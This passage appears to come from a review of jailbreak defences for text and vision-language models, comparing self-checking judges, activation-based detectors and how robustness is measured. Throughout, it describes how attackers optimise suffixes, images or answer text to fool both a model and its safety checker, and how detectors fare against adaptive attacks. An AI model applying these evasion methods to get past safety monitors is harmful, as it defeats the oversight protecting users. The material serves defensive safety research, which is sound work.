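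The judge accounted for only part of the drop in the figures. In the 59% case, the suffix got a harmful answer out of Vicuna in only 61% of attempts before the judge was applied, and the judge classified just 5% of cases correctly. In one test with Llama 2, the judge caught nothing. Most of the drop came from the attacker needing one string to both elicit a harmful answer and fool the judge, which made the string worse at eliciting the answer. Having a second target is therefore a real benefit, but its size depends on the attacker's skill, and Brown and colleagues say their attacks are not the strongest possible.

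The judge could also be attacked when it read only the answer. The team made the protected model include text aimed at the judge in its answer, again using a judge's weights to compute that text and placing no limit on the rest of the prompt. Vicuna's ASR was 67% when the judge read only the answer, and the judge stopped none of the harmful answers. The ASR was 21% when the judge also read the request.

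GPT-4 was the most robust judge of Vicuna: suffixes aimed at both models succeeded at most 10% of the time. GPT-4's weights are closed, so attackers had to develop these suffixes on open models and transfer them. That may explain part of its robustness, but not all of it, because OpenAI's moderation service is also closed and stopped none of the same attacks.

### Answering again without the picture

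Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent work for multimodal models in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, which introduced ECSO. They first tested five vision-language models on VLSafe's harmful text questions paired with ordinary, unaltered photos, which an attacker can send without access to the weights. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the photos, all five gave harmless answers close to 100% of the time.

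The same models were much better at judging whether answers were safe than at refusing unsafe requests. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, and asked each model to classify them as safe or unsafe. LLaVA classified over 95% of its own answers correctly with or without the image, so the images that disrupted its refusals hardly affected its judgement.

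ECSO combines the two findings. Let $F$ be the model, $v$ the image, $x$ the user's question, and each $P$ a fixed prompt that the developer writes.

1. **Answer as usual.** The model produces a first answer, $\tilde{y} = F(v, x)$, which the user does not yet see.
2. **Check it.** The model receives the image, the question and its answer, and decides whether the answer is harmful: $s = F(v, P_{\text{det}}(x, \tilde{y}))$. If it decides the answer is safe, the user gets $\tilde{y}$ and the process ends.
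3. **Turn the image into text.** The model describes the picture, $c = F(v, P_{\text{trans}}(x))$. It has the question in front of it, so that it includes the details the question depends on.
4. **Answer again without the image.** The model works from the description and the question alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical: $y = F(\varnothing, P_{\text{gen}}(c, x))$.

The last step turns harmful content hidden in an image into text, the form in which the language model learned to refuse such content. As with MLLM-Protector, the user still gets an answer after a false alarm. False alarms were rare, occurring on 0 to 4.6% of harmless queries depending on the model and benchmark.

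ECSO raised LLaVA's average share of harmless answers across eight categories of harm from 48.8% to 86.4% on MM-SafetyBench images that combined a generated picture with written key words. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, which matches neither its category scores nor the 37.6-point gain it reports.) On VLSafe, the share rose by 71.3 points to 91.8%. Neither attack needs access to the model's weights, and MM-SafetyBench images can show anything.

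Removing the image accounts for only about six points of the improvement on VLSafe. Gou and colleagues tested a version that kept the image next to its description in the final step, and it still reached 85.6%. They report a larger difference on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the image. Some of the benefit must come from the instruction to be harmless and ethical, because ECSO beat the 81.9% that LLaVA scored on text-only versions of the same questions, and Gou and colleagues attribute this to the instruction's wording.

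ECSO also depends on the language model's ability to identify requests it should refuse. ECSO's main results leave out five of MM-SafetyBench's 13 categories because even text-only models handled them badly.

### Why ECSO did little for a newer model

*Risk Awareness Injection* tested ECSO on Qwen3-VL-8B in February 2026, as a competitor to its own method. ECSO barely lowered the average attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K, from 18.81% to 18.16%. The attacks are ready-made, with no limit on the text or the image, and need no access to the model's weights.

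The newer model was already running under a safety prompt, but it still had a large weakness that doesn't show in the average. The test paired each of three styles of attack text with four kinds of image: random noise, generated pictures, natural photos and blanks. Two of the text styles almost never worked. The third, which wraps the request in a ready-made template, succeeded 52.8% of the time on average without ECSO and 51.2% with it. AdaShield, a defence that adds a protective prompt, cut the overall average success rate to 4.59%, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

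The likelier reason is that the attack was in the text. ECSO converts the picture to text and then removes the picture, which does not help if the picture is blank and the template is still in the question. A template that gets past the language model's text-trained refusals will get past them again in step 4. The result for LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older model, supports this. Its ASR started far higher and also barely changed, from 49.15% to 47.22%.

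Step 2 should still have flagged the answer as harmful. It may have failed because the check includes the user's question, which exposes the judge to the template. Or it may have flagged the answer correctly, but ECSO then generates a second answer instead of refusing, and that answer may have been harmful too. The published averages can't separate these explanations, though they have different remedies. The first calls for a better judge, and the second only for blocking the answer.

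ECSO also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual reasoning, from 60.1 to 55.3, while the original study by Gou and colleagues had found almost no loss on older models. One reason for caution is that in the MM-SafetyBench results in *Risk Awareness Injection*, ECSO's ASR is almost exactly 92% of the undefended figure in every category, an unlikely pattern for separate measurements. The JailBreakV-28K figures do not show this pattern.

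### Safety concerns that come too late

In *SafetyReminder*, presented at AAAI in 2026, Tang, Xin and colleagues found that a model's harmful answer often contains signs that the model recognised the harm after writing it. They recorded where safety-related words occurred in the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B to harmful requests. The words clustered at the beginning, where a model refuses, and at the end, where a model that has just given harmful instructions adds that the activity is illegal or dangerous. Few appeared in between. They call this "delayed safety awareness".

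This helps to explain why checking a finished answer works better than relying on the model to refuse. Once the answer is written, the harmful content is there in plain text, and the model responds to it. A closing warning is weaker evidence than a verdict, though, because models may have learned to add one routinely to risky-sounding answers. The warning also doesn't keep the instructions from a user who wanted them.

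Tang and colleagues tried to make the model react to harmful content earlier. They trained a "soft prompt", a short sequence of vectors that the model processes like words but that corresponds to no actual words. While the model writes, the system pauses at regular intervals and adds the soft prompt to the unfinished answer. A small classifier then scores the model's internal state for signs that the model detects harm. If the score is high enough, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the answer continues.

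Training combined two losses, $L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{cls}}$. The first trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening and continue normally after a harmless one. The second makes the model's internal state easier for the classifier to read. Both were necessary because the model could still fail to refuse even when the harm was detectable in its internal state.

On FigStep, again with ready-made images and no access to the weights, the ASR fell from 74.9% to 2.6% for LLaVA and from 26.6% to 0.3% for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL, the newer model, needed much less help to use its existing knowledge. An ordinary safety reminder, a defence called Self-Reminder, cut its ASR to 4.6% but left LLaVA's at 72.0%.

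SafetyReminder lacks some of the simplicity that made self-evaluation attractive. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs access to the model's internals, 512 examples to train the classifier, and another 512 for the soft prompt. The classifier also makes it partly an activation-based detector.

### A second copy that works in parallel

LLM Self Defense and ECSO can judge an answer only after the model has written it. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead has one copy of the model answer the request while another checks the request, and holds back the answer until the second copy reports no problem. For a normal request, the checker only has to output "No", so most users notice no delay. However, the checker doesn't see what the model actually wrote.

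The team wrote two versions of the question. The direct version asks the checker to quote any part of the request that breaks its safety policy. The intent version asks it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary. They tested both versions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against ten kinds of text jailbreak. The attackers could not access either model's weights, but they could word their prompts however they liked. They built some of the attacks on open models and then transferred them.

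These tests give the clearest evidence that the judge improves with the model. On 1,000 jailbreaks written by people, GPT-3.5 missed 98.2% when asked the direct question, and GPT-4 missed 0.4%. Across all ten kinds of attack, adding the direct question lowered GPT-4's average attack success rate from 31.5% to 5.0%, but lowered GPT-3.5's only from 65.5% to 59.8%.

GPT-3.5 is also a counterexample to the claim that recognising harm is easier than refusing it. It complied with 25.6% of those 1,000 jailbreaks, so it was much better at refusing them than at spotting them. With the intent question, GPT-3.5 missed only 1.5%, and its average ASR over the ten kinds of attack fell to 23.6%. Whether a weaker model can judge itself seems to depend heavily on how the developer words the question. For GPT-4, the direct question worked better.

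Even GPT-4 was poor at judging harmful requests in Bengali. Its direct check missed 14.2% of them, although the model gave unsafe answers to only 7.6%. Together, the check and the model's own safeguards reduced unsafe answers to 1.2%, because they did not always fail on the same requests.

Calling GPT-4 twice for every request is expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained cheaper checkers. They had GPT-4 apply both questions to 38,961 prompts from a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, then fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B for each question on the results. When the intent version guarded GPT-4, the average ASR was 8.9%, somewhat worse than when GPT-4 guarded itself with its better question. On their own, the two checkers missed an average of 22.0% and 18.4% of attacks, compared with 26.3% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model built on the newer Llama 3.1.

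The team also attacked the checkers alone, without a protected model behind them. These white-box attacks added text optimised to get a "safe" verdict, with no limit on how far it could differ from ordinary language. The check from LLM Self Defense failed 99% of the time and the original Llama Guard failed every time, while the tuned checkers failed 8% and 9% of the time. Attacks on the whole system succeeded more often than the low averages suggest. A black-box tool that rewrites requests without limit had an ASR of 22% when it could target GPT-3.5 and the direct-question checker together, up from 7% when it targeted only GPT-3.5.

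The tuned checker has its own weights and training data, which makes it a guard model. It keeps the question used in self-evaluation, which requires it to find the harmful part of a request, or state the user's intent, before it gives a verdict. Wang and colleagues think this is why it was harder to fool than Llama Guard, which gives its verdict first. They left multimodal jailbreaks out of the study, so nobody has yet shown that the same training would help when the harmful part of a request is in an image.

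## The case for reading the model's internal activations

Guard models and self-evaluation both depend on a model writing the correct verdict. Some researchers think safeguards shouldn't be limited to these two options, because a model's internal activations can contain signs of harm that never appear in its text. A checker could read those activations directly, before the model writes anything.

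Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They kept the typed request plainly harmful and added an image. Even a blank image, which anyone can attach without access to the weights, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on one benchmark by 28.13%. They then compared the model's internal states for harmless inputs, harmful inputs it refused and harmful inputs it answered, and found that the three groups occupied separate regions. The direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated refusals from jailbreaks. On this account, the model's internal state still reflects the harm, but the image moves that state out of the region that leads to a refusal.

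This seems to contradict the evidence discussed by Guo and colleagues that an image largely erases the internal difference between safe and unsafe instructions. Wei and colleagues reply that the earlier work used requests whose harmful words had been moved into the image, so the changed wording could have caused the effect. Both findings could be true, since a model may detect harm stated in text but miss harm it has to infer from a picture.

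Text-only research supports the same conclusion. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studied AI agents whose actions were unsafe as a sequence, even though no single message was harmful. This risk was readable in the guard models' internal states but missing from their verdicts, so an external detector can also hold information that its verdict leaves out.

### How close the model is to refusing

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that the model is inclined to refuse. It starts with a list of words that models use when refusing, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "warning". These words define a refusal vector $r$, which has one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other token.

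Each layer of the model produces a hidden state at every position of the input. HiddenDetect converts the one at the last position into a vector of scores over the vocabulary, using the same matrix that the model uses to choose its next word. The score at layer $l$ is the cosine similarity between this vector, $h_l$, and the refusal vector, $r$: $F_l = h_l \cdot r / (\lVert h_l \rVert \lVert r \rVert)$.

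In an invented vocabulary of four words, "sorry", "illegal", "here" and "sure", the refusal vector is $(1,1,0,0)$. If a harmful request gives $h = (2,1,2,0)$, then $F = 3/(3 \times 1.41) = 0.71$. A harmless request with $h = (0,1,2,2)$ gives $F = 1/(3 \times 1.41) = 0.24$.

The detector then computes the area under the curve of $F_l$ over a range of layers. If the harmful request scores 0.50, 0.71 and 0.60 on three neighbouring layers, the area is $(0.50+0.71)/2 + (0.71+0.60)/2 = 1.26$. If the harmless request scores 0.20, 0.24 and 0.20, its area is 0.44. With a threshold of 1.0, HiddenDetect flags only the harmful request.

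Jiang and colleagues chose the layers by comparing six safe and six unsafe prompts and keeping the range where the gap between the two groups was larger than at the final layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, this was layers 16 to 29. On images containing written instructions from FigStep, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, about chance, without the chosen layers.

Across four test sets, HiddenDetect's average AUROC was 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. The attacks were ready-made, and the attacker had no access to the weights but faced no limit on the image. However, some of the unsafe prompts used to choose the layers HiddenDetect reads have the same format as the attacks in the test sets.

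HiddenDetect did much worse in a later test in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), which set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. At that threshold, HiddenDetect missed all the FigStep images, which are again ready-made attacks that need no access to weights. Its F1 score on visual attacks was 0.11. A detector with a good average AUROC may still catch few attacks at a threshold this strict.

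Part of the problem may be that HiddenDetect measures the model's inclination to refuse, which is what a jailbreak tries to suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked later in jailbreaks, especially those with generated images. Attacks also succeeded more often when the peak came late. If Wei and colleagues are right that harm and refusal lie along different directions in the model's activations, a detector might work better if it looked for harm instead.

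### Training a small classifier on the activations

The simplest way to look for harm is a linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They read the heads just before the model produced its first word. With plenty of training data, more than half the heads could separate malicious from harmless inputs with over 80% accuracy. With only one or two pairs of examples, a small number still could, which the team called "safety heads".

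Switching off 32 attention heads lowered LLaVA's refusal rate by 15% and barely affected its general ability, which suggests that the model uses these heads when it refuses. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because a probe can succeed by picking up any difference between two sets of inputs, such as the style of the pictures.

The detector joins the activations of the selected heads and feeds them to a logistic regression. When it flags a request, the system adds a warning to the prompt and lets the model answer, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA still accepted 90.0% of harmless requests, down from 94.9%.

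Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, suggest why models can register that an input is harmful and still fail to refuse it. In the models they studied, the attention heads that mattered most for refusing were mainly in the earlier layers, but harmful and harmless inputs separated most clearly in the middle layers. The separation faded as later layers turned the internal state into words. The heads that drive refusal may therefore act before the model has processed the input's meaning.

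Their method, SASA, feeds the later information back. For each token, let $H_s$ be the vector at a safety layer and $H_f$ the vector at a slightly later layer with a richer representation of the input. SASA replaces $H_s$ with

$$\frac{\langle H_s, H_f \rangle}{\langle H_f, H_f \rangle} H_f$$

The new vector lies along the line of the later one, and its length depends on how much the two overlap. The model continues from there, and a linear probe on its output scores decides whether to refuse. (The "earlier" layer is not very early. For LLaVA the team projected layer 15 onto layer 13, because more distant layers represent information too differently.)

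The table gives results before and after adding each defence, with ASR in percent. The attacks use ready-made MM-SafetyBench inputs, with no access to the model's weights and no limit on the image. Usefulness is measured by MM-Vet score for safety heads and by average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks for SASA, so the two usefulness figures cannot be compared.

| Defence and model | ASR | Usefulness |
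|---|---|---|
| Safety heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.2 → 3.6 | 31.7 → 32.2 |
| Safety heads, MiniGPT4-7B | 77.7 → 4.8 | 26.3 → 25.3 |
| Safety heads, Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.9 → 3.5 | 47.9 → 47.9 |
| SASA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.9 → 0.6 | 56.9 → 56.5 |
| SASA, MiniGPT-v2-7B | 98.9 → 1.3 | 52.0 → 51.1 |
| SASA, Qwen-VL-7B | 91.5 → 0.1 | 61.9 → 61.4 |

These reductions are large and took very little training. SASA's probe needed only 330 examples, and on LLaVA it did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. But both studies counted refusals by keyword, and the 330 examples came from the same six datasets as the main tests, so a probe could score well by learning which dataset an input came from.

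To check for this, Wang and colleagues used harmful and harmless inputs with the same structure and trained on only ten samples. On LLaVA, SASA still classified 97.5% of the MM-SafetyBench pairs correctly. A plain linear probe reached 97.0%, so SASA's projection added only 0.5 percentage points. The projection helped more on VLGuard, where it raised MiniGPT-v2's accuracy from 70.9% to 93.1%.

### Comparing the parts with the whole

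FlowGuard, which Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, needs no harmful examples. It looks for inputs in which the picture and the words combine strangely. The detector runs the protected model three times: on the text alone, on the image with a neutral request to describe it, and on both together. Each time it records only the probabilities of the first token of the answer. Calling these $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$, it computes four numbers:

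$$U_v = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm} \parallel P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm} \parallel P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t \parallel P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm})$$

The first two measure how far the joint prediction departs from the text-only and image-only predictions. $R$ measures how well the text-only and image-only predictions agree with each other. $S$, which the paper calls synergy, measures whether combining the text and image makes the model more certain. If the text-only and image-only predictions are each split evenly between two tokens, each has an entropy $H$ of 1 bit. If the joint prediction makes one of those tokens 90% likely and the other 10%, its entropy is 0.47 bits and $S$ is 0.53 bits. In attacks, $S$ often becomes negative.

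An Isolation Forest, an algorithm that scores how easily a point can be split off from the rest, learns the usual values from 10,000 harmless questions about photos. FlowGuard flags anything too unusual. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it kept the attack success rate at or below 14.2% for every attack tested. On MM-SafetyBench, it cut the success rate of one white-box attack, which could change each pixel by up to 16/255 and add 20 tokens of text, from 96.0% to 8.7%. The false positive rate was 2.4%.

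FlowGuard also cut the attack success rate from 38.2% to 3.2% for direct harmful requests, which use neither a jailbreak technique nor the model's weights. It is not obvious why such requests would disturb the way a model combines text and images. The detector may partly be reacting to anything unlike an ordinary question about a photo.

Yeon and colleagues also tested FlowGuard against an adaptive attack, which no other detector in this section faced in its own study. The attacker knew how FlowGuard worked and had the protected model's gradients, but could not compute gradients through the Isolation Forest. The attack was designed to produce a harmful answer while keeping the four numbers close to their average for harmless inputs, with a weight setting the importance of staying close to that average. The description of the test gives no perturbation budget, though the paper's other image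 attacks allow 4/255 or 16/255.

| Weight on looking normal | ASR | Mean anomaly score (flagged above 0.5) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

The ASR here must count harmful answers before FlowGuard blocks anything, since the paper lists the attack with a 94.5% ASR as detected. Attacks that ignored the detector usually worked on the model and were easy to spot. When the attacker put most weight on looking normal, the detector could barely tell attacks from harmless inputs, but few attacks worked. This is evidence of a trade-off for this attacker, because the changes that produced harmful answers also disturbed the four numbers.

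The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that an attacker "can satisfy stealth or success, but not both". In the third row, 42.1% of attempts produced harmful answers, and their mean score was not far above the threshold. We cannot tell from the mean how many successful attempts scored below the threshold, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. The test also skipped every weight between 1 and 10, some of which might balance stealth and success better.

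The test also made the attacker's task harder than necessary by aiming for the average harmless input. To pass FlowGuard, an input only has to fall within the region the forest classifies as normal. An attacker could train a differentiable copy of the forest, or query the real one repeatedly, and aim for the edge of that region. The test also didn't cover answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. FlowGuard can monitor more than the first token. Monitoring three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks that had passed the first-token check, but tripled the delay.

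### Access, refitting and a shared encoder

HiddenDetect, safety heads and SASA all need the model's weights. Jing and colleagues give this as one reason for building SelfGuard outside the model. FlowGuard needs only next-token probabilities, which some APIs provide. When FlowGuard used the partial list of probabilities that OpenAI's API returns for GPT-4.1-mini, the average attack success rate was 10.4%.

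A detector also has to be refitted for each model, because the same activation can mean something different in another network. Azov and colleagues measured this effect with SALLIE, which compares an input's hidden states with stored examples and checks how many of the nearest ones are malicious. On Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, the F1 score for visual attacks was 0.50 with settings shared between models and 0.99 after the team adjusted the threshold. On SmolVLM2, fitting never raised it above 0.44. A detector with a good average score can also miss every attack from one source. When fitted to Google's Gemma-3, SALLIE missed all 140 attacks from a source that put malicious instructions in images as text, while the Phi-3.5 version caught them all. These attacks required no access to model weights and had no limit on pixel changes.

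These detectors depend on the protected model's own vision encoder, and this is the hardest limit to remove. An image that misleads the encoder also changes the activations the detector reads. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a detector adapted from GradSafe, which reads the model's gradients, on a white-box perturbation attack that Yeon and colleagues also ran, with a budget of 16/255. The adapted detector had an AUROC of 0.056, far worse than guessing. The paper's own detector scored 1.000 on the same attack, so such images do not defeat every internal signal.

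Zheng and colleagues also tested images with white-box adversarial perturbations that they describe as unnoticeable. Their detector cut the ASR from 66.2% to 1.3% on one set and from 65.1% to 7.3% on another that it had not been trained on. But these images were optimised only to target the model's answers, not to make the safety heads look normal as well.

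## How robustness is measured

Tests like those by Zheng and colleagues measure how well a safeguard works against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. An attacker who knows about the safeguard can do better, yet papers often report both results as "attack success rate", and some report only the checker's accuracy. These figures can differ widely for the same safeguard.

### One set of counts, three results

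In the invented example near the beginning, the input check caught 80 of 100 jailbreak attempts, a recall of 80%. The model answered 8 of the 20 that got past the check, so the ASR against the two together was 8%.

Suppose the model without a checker would have answered 40 of the 100 attempts. The 8% is then what independent failures would give (0.4 × 0.2), but the same recall is compatible with other outcomes. If the model alone answers a share $m$ of the attempts and the checker misses a share $q$, then

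$$\max(0,\; m+q-1) \;\le\; \text{ASR} \;\le\; \min(m,\, q)$$

With $m = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$, the ASR can range from 0, if the model refuses everything the checker misses, to 20%, if the model answers all of it.

Now suppose the attacker finds out about the checker and rewrites all 100 attempts to get past it. The checker passes 70 of the new versions, but the rewriting has also made them less effective on the model, which answers 21 of the 70. The ASR after adaptation is 21%, more than twice the earlier figure and about half of what the attacker would get with no checker in the way. (Recall has fallen to 30%, which on its own makes the damage look worse than it is.)

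Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review and test of safeguards for text models, distinguish the first two quantities. They count an attack as successful only if the checker allows it and the output is harmful. One of their tests used 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared, which need no access to weights and have no limit on wording. Without a checker, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 7.8% of them. The original Llama Guard, used as an input check, blocked 43.7% of the prompts but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only to 6.2%. If it had blocked successful and unsuccessful prompts at the same rate, the ASR would have been about 4.4%, but the model would have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway.

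Their "pass guardrail rate", the share of attempts that a checker allows, is harder to compare between input and output checks. For the output checks built on guard models, it equals the ASR for every attack, apparently because only a harmful answer can count as a miss. An input check gets a miss for every jailbreak it passes, even if the model then refuses. GuardReasoner, a text guard model, had an average pass rate of 28.0% on inputs and 14.1% on outputs, which looks like a large advantage for checking outputs. The average ASRs were 13.5% and 14.1%. (These averages cover nine kinds of text jailbreak with no overall limit on wording, some of them computed with the protected model's weights.)

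### Scoring the checker alone

Many checkers give each input a score $s$ and flag it if $s$ is above a threshold. F1 describes the results at one threshold, and it changes with the threshold and with the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test. AUROC and AUPRC cover all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, which equals the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe items in the test.

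Recall at a fixed FPR is closer to what an operator needs. The tester picks the threshold $t_\alpha$ at which the checker wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of safe items, often 1% or less, and reports the recall there:

$$\text{Recall at } \alpha = P(s_{\text{unsafe}} > t_\alpha), \quad \text{where } P(s_{\text{safe}} > t_\alpha) = \alpha$$

Two hypothetical detectors show why this matters. Each scores 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe inputs. Detector A ranks 40 blatant attacks highest, followed by 50 harmless photos of documents, the other 60 attacks, and then the remaining 950 safe inputs. Detector B ranks 90 attacks above everything else but doesn't recognise the other 10, which are spread evenly among the safe inputs in its ranking.

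| | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.97 | 0.75 | 40% | 100% |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 90% | 91% |

Detector A has the higher AUROC, but it misses 60 of the 100 attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including those above 50%, where no service would operate. AUPRC ranks the detectors more usefully here, though both scores would fall if the test had more safe inputs. A is still the better choice for a service that can tolerate a false positive rate of 5%.

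A detector can have a fairly good AUROC and still miss attacks at a strict threshold. HiddenDetect, for example, had a fairly good AUROC on FigStep but caught none of the FigStep images at a strict threshold.

### What the standard test sets contain

The studies above repeatedly use three sets of ready-made attacks, all from 2023 or 2024. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put much or all of the harmful content in the image. JailBreakV-28K mostly tests whether jailbreak text written for language models also works on multimodal ones, so much of its harmful content is in the typed text.

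These sets let researchers compare defences on the same inputs, but a good score on them is limited evidence of robustness. The inputs are fixed, so they aren't adapted to the checker under test. They are also all attacks, so researchers need harmless inputs from elsewhere to measure a false positive rate. If those look different from the attacks, the checker can score well by recognising the format. Jing and colleagues had to typeset harmless questions to rule that out for SelfGuard. The sets are also public, so a guard model's developers may have trained it on them or on similar data.

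Each item also combines several things that could make an attack work. A high ASR on FigStep could come from the choice of request, its wording or its presentation as an image, and the score doesn't separate these causes. Larger collections such as OmniSafeBench-MM add more attacks and defences but don't isolate the causes either.

### Varying one factor at a time

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a test set for separating the effects of wording, image and delivery. It combines each of 272 harmful requests with six ways of wording it, five kinds of related image and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed, or written in an image), giving 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 inputs. Researchers can then compare inputs that differ in only one respect, so a difference in the results has one likely cause.

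All the inputs were run on 16 models, with no access to weights and no limit on the text or image. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. Across the models, the gap between the most and least effective wordings was more than 40 percentage points.

The images had a smaller effect. The attack success rate was 34.8% with no image. A blank control image raised it by 2.2 points, while a picture of an authorisation document raised it by 13.0 points. The models therefore seem to have responded mainly to what the picture implied about the request.

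Surprisingly, typed instructions succeeded more often (50.7%) than the same instructions written in an image (40.6%). Some of the gap could have come from models misreading the image, but the rates were still 50.9% and 42.3% after the team removed inputs that the models had misunderstood. So writing a request in an image does not generally make it more dangerous, even though FigStep and many defences are based on that idea. The difference between the two forms varied widely by model, from 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 to 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

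Wang, Wang and colleagues call wording the dominant source of variation. They measure variation as the range from the lowest to the highest ASR, and in 14 of the 16 models that range was wider across harmful requests than across wordings. But a range over 272 requests will naturally be wider than one over six wordings, so these ranges can't show which factor matters most.

MMJailBench tests models without a separate checker, but the same inputs could show whether a checker's recall drops when a request moves from text to image, or when an official-looking document appears beside it. The test would also need matching harmless inputs, because without them a checker that flags every authorisation document would look excellent. The inputs are also fixed, so even a perfect score would not show how well the checker handles an attacker who adapts.

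### What an adaptive test has to specify

For an image attack by someone with the weights, the adaptive attacker's problem is roughly this:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{model}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{checker}}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is small when the protected model gives the harmful answer, and $L_{\text{checker}}$ is small when the checker calls the input safe. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the attack's effort goes into fooling the checker, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For an output check, $L_{\text{checker}}$ depends on the model's answer.

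Evaluations should state what access the attacker had to each part of the system, because an attacker could realistically have white-box access to an open guard model but only query access to a closed assistant. They should also report the share of attempts in which the answer is harmful and the checker lets it through. Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard against the right kind of attacker but did not report this share.

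The test should cover a range of values for $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, since the most damaging balance is hard to guess in advance. This also shows whether the attack is working properly. An attacker with a larger budget can always leave part of it unused, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as $\epsilon$ grows. If the measured success rate falls as $\epsilon$ grows, the search has probably failed, and the drop should not be counted as evidence of robustness. SelfGuard's AUROC was higher against images with no perturbation limit than against images with a budget of 32/255. That makes sense for an attacker who wasn't trying to evade the detector, but it would be a warning sign in an adaptive test.

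The number of tries matters as much as the budget. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common form of ASR counts a request as broken if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If tries are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. The hypothetical system with an 8% attack success rate would have a 57% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are much harder than others, but a single-try figure can still make a system look far safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

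Nguyen and colleagues also tried this without any jailbreak. They sent 50 plainly harmful text requests to Llama 2-7B, without altering the requests or using the model's weights. When they generated one response per request, none of their three graders found a harmful answer. When they generated 100 per request at their software's default randomness setting, one of the graders judged that the model had given a harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of those judgments may be errors, because the grader had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one.

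The meaning of "adaptive" also needs checking, because in *SoK* it means only that the attack produces different inputs for different systems. One such attack, which adjusts its messages over a conversation, had an ASR above 90% against 11 of the 13 checker set-ups, but its ASR was already 91% without a checker. It needed no access to weights and had no limit on wording, but nobody had designed it around any particular checker.

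### Security, efficiency and usefulness

A safeguard can also pass every robustness test and still be unusable. Wang, Ji and colleagues therefore judge safeguards on three criteria. They measure security by the ASR and the pass rate, efficiency by the delay and graphics memory that the checker adds to the model, and utility by the false positive rate on harmless requests.

They measured usefulness on two sets of harmless requests: ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and requests from OR-Bench that sound harmful. The false positive rate depends so much on the choice of harmless requests that it means little unless the paper describes them. SelfDefend with its direct question wrongly flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench requests, while no checker flagged more than 8.3% of the AlpacaEval ones.

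The team also rescaled five measures to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged them into one score. GuardReasoner on inputs had the lowest average attack success rate but came last, because it was slow and used the most memory. Meta's small Prompt Guard came first, although it let through 59.7% of the attacks. The ranking results from giving memory the same weight as attack success, and the rescaling also makes it depend on which other checkers are compared. The separate figures are therefore more useful than the combined score.

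### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Every ASR depends on a grader, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer was harmful. The grader is part of the experiment, but it does much the same job as the checker in the product and is often the same kind of model. Guo and colleagues found near-zero agreement between keyword matching and Llama Guard, an early sign that graders may be unreliable. Most of the newer evidence about graders comes from text models.

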